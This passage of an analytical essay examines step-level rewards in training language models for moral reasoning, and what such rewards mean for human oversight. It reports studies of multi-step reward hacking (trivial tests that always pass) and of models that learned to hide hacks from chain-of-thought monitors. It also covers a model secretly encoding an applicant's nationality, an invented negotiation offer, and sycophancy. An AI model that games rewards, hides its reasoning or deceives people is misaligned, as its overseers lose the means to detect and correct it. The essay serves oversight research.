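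The researchers tested this on 40 datasets in 18 languages, covering sentiment, emotion and hate speech. The table shows average F1 scores for training on majority labels and for their multitask version, in which one model has a separate output for each group:

| Task | Majority labels | Separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 42.7 | 54.1 |
| Emotion | 45.1 | 49.2 |
| Hate speech | 61.2 | 73.9 |

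In many datasets, the number of annotators equalled the number of labels per item, so each annotator counted as a group. The averages therefore don't isolate the effect of clustering. Some of the majority-label models also seem to have learned almost nothing. The majority-label model scored 23.5 on Nigerian Pidgin sentiment, about what a model would get by always answering "negative". It scored 26.5 on Mozambican Portuguese, about what a model would get by always answering "neutral".

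The evaluation also doesn't measure how accurately the model represents minority views. Belay and colleagues take a majority vote of the groups' outputs as the final prediction and compare it with the majority label, so the scores only show that learning from groups can help to predict the majority.

Groups could nevertheless suit moral reasoning. The contradiction in the nurse's case comes from combining Ana's, Ben's and Carla's judgements, and it disappears if each of them represents a group with a consistent position. A group's majority votes can still contradict each other, but this is less likely when its members think alike. However, two strict annotators may be grouped together because they both reject most steps, and a developer could mistake their strictness for a shared moral view.

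### Acting on one answer

An obvious objection to keeping the minority's labels is that the model must still give one answer. Fleisig and colleagues accept that this is a problem for perspectivist work. Models usually produce a single output, and researchers mostly evaluate it against a majority label, even when they have kept the minority's labels until then.

One reply is that an answer can often satisfy people who seem to disagree. In Fleisig and colleagues' example, one annotator wants a reply to be non-discriminatory and another wants it to be concise, and a reply can be both. The nurse could ask the patient to reconsider before she decides anything. But rubrics already reward such compromises, which may be one reason why high-scoring moral answers resemble each other. And if the patient refuses, she must either tell the daughter or not, and waiting until he dies means choosing not to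 tell her while he is alive.

Personalisation would give each user an answer that fits their own values. Fleisig and colleagues doubt that this solves the problem, because it could also support misinformation that a user already believes. Developers would still have to decide when a personalised answer is appropriate. In the nurse's case, an answer fitted to her values would affect the daughter, who has no say in it.

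A stronger reply is that societies regularly make binding decisions without agreeing on values, by using procedures that people can examine and challenge. Fleisig and colleagues describe a range of such procedures for labelling, from counting everyone's judgement equally to relying on experts, including people with relevant lived experience. Doctors should decide whether a disease is hereditary, but their training gives them no special authority over how much a promise matters. A developer could therefore use different rules for different steps, as long as the verdict follows from the steps.

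The individual labels are worth keeping even when a developer needs one answer. With them, the developer can vote on the premises now and switch to voting on the conclusion later, or require unanimity before a model advises anyone to break a promise. If the dataset contains only the majority's row, nobody can tell that Ben and Carla rejected the conclusion for different reasons, or that Ben might change his mind if the disease turned out to be harmless.

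## What step-level rewards do to human oversight

Developers who keep every annotator's labels can reopen a disputed judgement after a model has learned from it. Some safety researchers hope step-level rewards can give people stronger control. If people approve a model's work one step at a time, they may be able to oversee it even when they can't judge its final results.

### The case for approving steps

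Suppose a city asks a model to plan its flood defences. Nobody will know for decades whether the plan works, so an outcome reward would have to rely on something quicker to measure, such as how much the city council likes the plan. A capable model would then learn to please the council, and misleading the council might be the easiest way to do it. Engineers, however, can check today whether the model used the right rainfall records and whether the proposed wall height follows from them. They can approve these steps because they understand them, without trusting a forecast of whether the plan will work.

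Safety researchers were making this argument by 2022, but they also saw that a developer who trains a whole system on one measured result will usually do better on that measure than one who insists that every part make sense on its own. A plan made of a thousand sensible steps can also be hard to judge as a whole.

Scoring each step separately doesn't provide this kind of safety by itself. Ordinary reinforcement learning reinforces a step for its own reward and for the later rewards it makes possible, so a model can learn a step that looks harmless but sets up a later trick. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) calls this multi-step reward hacking. The strategy earns a high reward although people wouldn't want it, and it needs at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone.

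### MONA: approval in advance

Their method, myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), removes later rewards from the calculation. Ordinary training favours the step with the highest value of

reward now + expected later rewards,

while MONA favours the step with the highest value of

reward now + approval.

Approval is an overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects for the rest of the task. It can come from a person, a model trained on human judgements or even a slow process such as a research project. The model being trained can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that the overseer expects to be useful, so it gains nothing from preparing a trick that the overseer doesn't foresee.

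In one experiment, the team at Google DeepMind trained Gemini 1.5 Flash to write tests for a program and then to write the program. The model earned a reward for correct tests, even if they covered very little, and another for a program that passed them. Suppose the program must recognise words that read the same backwards. "Level", "noon" and "radar" are all correct test cases, and the right output for each is "yes", so a program that always outputs "yes" will pass. With invented numbers, the model's choice of tests looks like this:

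| Tests | Reward for correct tests | Expected reward for the program | Ordinary total | Approval | MONA total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied | 1 | 0.4 | 1.4 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| All "yes" | 1 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.1 | 1.1 |

The model under ordinary training learned to write tests that all had the same answer. It earned a high measured reward, but its programs did badly on thorough tests that the researchers had held back. The MONA model earned a lower measured reward but did much better on the held-back tests. These results come from ten training runs with each method. Ordinary training in this experiment already gave each step its own reward, so step-level rewards alone did not prevent the problem.

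Approval must not depend on what happens after the step. This rules out the method in *Math-Shepherd*, for example, which rewards a step based on the outcomes of sampled continuations. Farquhar and colleagues found that multi-step reward hacking could return when approval used observed outcomes, even though training considered only one step at a time.

Sotopia-RL has roughly this combination. It compares alternatives for a single turn, as MONA would, but its scores come from a judge that knows how each negotiation ended. The turn in which the seller invents an offer of $95 gets a high reward because the buyer later gives in. An overseer who knew that nobody had made the offer could refuse to approve that turn, however well it might work.

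MONA keeps a model from learning strategies that people can't follow, including excellent ones as well as harmful ones. Farquhar and colleagues mention a famous move by the Go program AlphaGo that turned out to be brilliant but baffled top players, so an overseer would have marked it down. In January 2025, they judged that the risks from systems of the time were too limited to justify losing such strategies, and recommended studying MONA rather than using it immediately. MONA also can't prevent hacks that take only one step, such as sycophancy, and it leaves the model with an incentive to make a bad step look good to whoever approves it.

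### Approval without agreement or results

In the programming experiment, the held-back tests showed that the overseer's approval had led to better programs. Comparable tests are seldom available for advice and moral reasoning, and their absence has different consequences in each.

When overseers approve a step in advice, they are predicting how it will affect the listener. Every overseer understands the question "Have you asked your manager why?", but understanding it doesn't tell them how this listener will take it or whether the answer will help. Overseers can improve such predictions only by finding out later what happened to the people advised. Under MONA, they can follow up in this way to test the finished model, as long as the results don't become the reward.

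In the nurse's case, an overseer who approves the step "her health outweighs the promise" is making a value judgement. Following up with the family wouldn't settle it, because two overseers could know exactly how things turned out and still disagree about whether the nurse did right.

The part of the argument about understanding still holds. Overseers can understand a step even if they reject it, and a model trained with MONA has no incentive to pursue plans they can't understand. This protects against a model that manipulates the nurse for some hidden purpose. It doesn't ensure that the approved advice is good, and the overseer's own moral views will shape which plans the model learns.

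Disagreement can also weaken the protection if different people approve different steps. Suppose ten overseers judge a three-step argument, and seven approve each step. As few as one of them may approve all three, in which case the model would be following an argument that almost nobody accepted in full. Asking each overseer to judge the whole argument, and recording how many accept all of it, would at least reveal the problem.

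### A penalty that reached the written reasoning

People can oversee a model by approving its steps or by reading its reasoning trace for signs of trouble. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses *monitorability* to mean how well people can tell what a system is doing and whether it works as intended. According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), the evidence for this includes the system's actions and outputs.

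Reasoning traces can be very useful evidence. In *CoT Monitoring*, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model during training at OpenAI, using GPT-4o to detect reward hacking in programming tasks. GPT-4o did much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only the actions and outputs, because the model often wrote down its plan to subvert the task.

The same research found that models penalised strongly enough for writing such plans learn to hide their intent. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique*, concludes that developers should train only on the final output. Training on the trace gradually destroys the developer's best means of detecting misbehaviour.

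Google later did this by accident. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), the company describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also reached the model's written reasoning. The details are in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), and Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the main figures:

| Measure | Change during the run |
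|---|---|
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms in its reasoning | down 61% |
| Share of hacks that it didn't mention | from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone who watched only the model's language would have concluded that the penalty was working. The solutions were getting worse.

If the run began with 100 hacks, and the number of hacks rose by the same 26 percent as the signs of them, the model would have started with 11 silent hacks and 89 that it mentioned, and finished with 46 silent hacks and 80 that it mentioned. Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks would have fallen by only about a tenth, far less than the 61 percent fall in the use of hacking terms. Perhaps the model still mentioned many of its hacks, but in fewer or milder words.

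Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader couldn't see the reasoning. The model's mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the change in wording. The comparison is weaker evidence that the penalty increased hacking, because training often increases hacking when hacks earn reward, and some or all of the 26 percent rise might have happened anyway. This was also a small run that wasn't used in any released model.

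Other models might respond more slowly. Cheng notes that Gemini models, even the weaker ones, are better than OpenAI's at controlling what their reasoning shows. But Baker and colleagues saw concealment in an OpenAI model, so the problem isn't limited to Google's models.

### When leaving something out costs nothing

Scores on written steps probably do less damage to oversight in mathematics than in coding. A model that needs to write down an intermediate sum will get more answers wrong if it leaves the sum out, and an outcome reward then trains it to include the sum again. But a coding model can leave out "this only works for the cases in the test" without lowering its outcome reward, because the program runs the same either way.

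This protection depends on models needing to write things down, which they need to do less and less. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

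The Chinese news site ifeng gives figures from the tests in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). Without writing out any steps, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. Previously tested models could only solve problems that would take the student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at keeping specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to do so over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models do this without being told to.

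Many moral dilemmas and requests for advice seem to need less step-by-step reasoning than a 40-minute competition problem. If so, a model could decide what the nurse should do without writing down the consideration behind its decision. Rewarding balanced traces would then teach the model to write them, whether or not they show what produced the decision.

### Scores on reasoning and scores on replies

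The argument for supervising steps and the argument against training on traces mostly concern different kinds of step, so they conflict less than they seem to. In the MONA experiment, the overseer approved tests that the model then used, so the model couldn't hide weak tests by describing them differently. In Google's run, the penalty affected text whose only use was to help people understand the model.

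The systems that reward social and moral tasks divide along similar lines:

| System | Text that affects the reward |
|---|---|
| Social-R1 | the reasoning trace and the chosen option |
| MoralReason | framework words in the reasoning, and the chosen action |
| *Hybrid Reward Normalization* | reasoning together with search queries and results |
| OpenPRM | sentences of the answer |
| Sotopia-RL and SocialRL | turns that the other player sees |
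| RLVER and AFlow | replies that the simulated user sees |

Singh's ratings of moral reasoning belong in the same group as Social-R1 and MoralReason. The process reward models for mathematics are harder to classify, because a worked solution is both the model's reasoning and something a reader may want.

Rewarding visible replies can teach a model bad behaviour, such as making false offers or flattering people. But the user can see the reply, and the developer can still look in the trace for a sentence like "she wants to hear that it wasn't her fault". Rewarding the trace may remove that sentence without removing the flattery. Similarly, Social-R1 penalises naming answer options early, to stop the model from choosing an answer first and then inventing reasoning to support it, but the penalty could teach the model to hide this instead.

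The separation isn't perfect, because one network writes both the replies and the reasoning. A model that learns never to mention something in its replies may also stop mentioning it in its reasoning. A good reply also doesn't guarantee a good reasoning trace, as *MoReBench*'s separate scores for the two show.

Developers may not lose much by leaving reasoning traces unscored. RLVER's best version reasoned before replying, although its reward depended only on its replies. Singh's models and the larger Social-R1 model also got most of their benefit without scores on their reasoning. The smaller Social-R1 model gained more from such scores, so small models may lose more without them.

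### Hidden failures without an answer key

Researchers found all the failures described so far because they had something to compare the reward with. Farquhar and colleagues had thorough tests, and Google could recognise hacks in the model's solutions.

*VeriGate* (Agrawal, Liu and Huang, 2026) reports what happens when a developer trains a model to raise the combined score of all the steps in a mathematical solution, using either the product of the scores or the lowest one. The step scores went up, but the share of answers that passed an independent check stayed flat. A model can easily raise the product without solving more problems, for example by writing fewer steps. Ten steps that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60, while three such steps have a product of 0.86.

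The scores were also less reliable on harder problems, where developers would need them most. They matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on a harder collection, where many correct solutions received low scores.

VeriGate relies on the answer check whenever it distinguishes between attempts. If a model solves a problem 5 percent of the time, a group of eight attempts has a 66 percent chance of containing no correct answer. The check then scores all eight the same, so training has nothing to compare. VeriGate uses the process reward model only in such groups. It compares the scores of steps with one another instead of rewarding high scores in themselves, which makes some kinds of reward hacking harder.

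Developers can't copy this for the nurse's case, because the method uses an answer check to determine when to apply the step scores. If a model learned to write moral reasoning that its judge scored higher without reasoning any better, developers would see the step scores rise and have no separate measure to make them suspicious. People could read the traces, but training would have shaped those same traces to score well with the judge. In their survey of training beyond human supervision, Yang and colleagues write that rewards generally become easier to exploit as they depend less on independent evidence. They also warn that a model and its evaluator can adapt to each other while performance by any outside standard stagnates or declines.

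Developers can detect some hidden failures without deciding which answer is correct. A developer could put the nurse's question to the model in two versions, one ending "I feel I should keep my word" and the other "I feel I should tell her". If the verdict usually follows the nurse's leaning but the traces never mention it, the traces are leaving out something that influences the model.

Such a test requires guessing the influence in advance. In another of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments, a model rewrote loan applications and then accepted or rejected them, while a monitor searched its notes for references to the applicant's nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to encode the nationality secretly and use it. The researchers knew to look for nationality because they had designed the task so that it affected how the loans turned out. A developer of a moral adviser doesn't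 know in advance which influences to look for. Finding an influence also doesn't prove it's improper, because the nurse's own conscience may be a good reason to advise her differently.

### Who writes the standard

If a rubric is the only check on moral reasoning, whoever writes it has a great deal of influence. Yang and colleagues describe a shift from human judgements about individual answers to evaluators that developers can reuse. With human judgements, hundreds of annotators might each decide a few cases about promises, and their disagreements would be visible in the data. With a rubric, one team can settle the matter in a sentence that a judge model will apply to every case.

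One sentence in MoReBench's expedition rubric deducts points for absolute positions. A laboratory that trained a model on it would discourage such positions in the model's replies to everyone. Some users will come from religious or philosophical traditions that contain absolute duties, and they may never learn that their view seldom appears because of a scoring rule.

A laboratory can reasonably reply that somebody has to decide. A model with no standard would repeat whatever its training text favoured, and letting each user choose would leave people like the nurse's daughter without protection. People will also hold the laboratory responsible if the model gives dangerous advice. These are good reasons for a laboratory to forbid some things, such as telling the nurse to forge a medical record. They are much weaker reasons for it to decide how much a promise weighs against a relative's health,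 since thoughtful people disagree about that and a laboratory has no special knowledge.

A rubric for reasoning traces needs more restraint than a rubric for replies. A nurse who dislikes a model's advice can argue with it or ask somebody else. But she will often see only a summary of the model's reasoning, or none of it, so she can't easily object when training has taught the model to leave out a consideration.

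### Published criteria, human review and unscored traces

Publishing the criteria is the simplest safeguard. Critics could object to the expedition rubric's rule against absolute positions only because they could read it. A laboratory would also need to publish the weights, the formula that combines them and the instructions to the judge model. The ambiguity in MoReBench's printed formula shows why publishing the wording of the criteria isn't enough. Publishing experts' objections to the criteria would also help readers tell settled points from contested ones.

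Published criteria don't reveal whether a model has learned to exploit them, so people also need to review its output. The review has to be *held out*, meaning that its results never become training rewards, or the model will adapt to the reviewers as well. The most useful reviewers would be people who didn't write the rubric and who hold different moral views, and they should judge the replies without seeing the criteria. If the judge model's scores rise during training and the reviewers' scores stay flat, the model may be exploiting the criteria. VeriGate got a similar flat result from an answer check. Human ratings revealed such a gap in the Sotopia-RL study, where they hardly rose when extra reward dimensions raised the scores GPT-4o gave.

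If 2 percent of a model's replies contain a serious hidden fault, reviewers must read about 150 replies to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one. If they recognise only half of the faults they see, they must read about 300 to have the same chance of recognising one. Where reviewers disagree about values, a change in their average score may reflect a change of reviewers, so the developer should have the same people score replies from before and after training.

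Leaving traces unscored gives human overseers one more source of evidence, and it works best when the developer has decided beforehand how to respond to a worrying trace. Stopping the run to look for the cause preserves that evidence. Deleting every training example whose trace admits to a shortcut undermines it, because the remaining examples either took no shortcut or didn't mention one, and the model may learn to stop mentioning them.

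An unscored trace can still be incomplete, particularly now that models can do so much without writing it down. Developers can also break the rule without noticing, as Google did. Before each run, they could plant a distinctive sentence in some traces and check whether any reward changes, which would mean a grader is reading text it shouldn't see.
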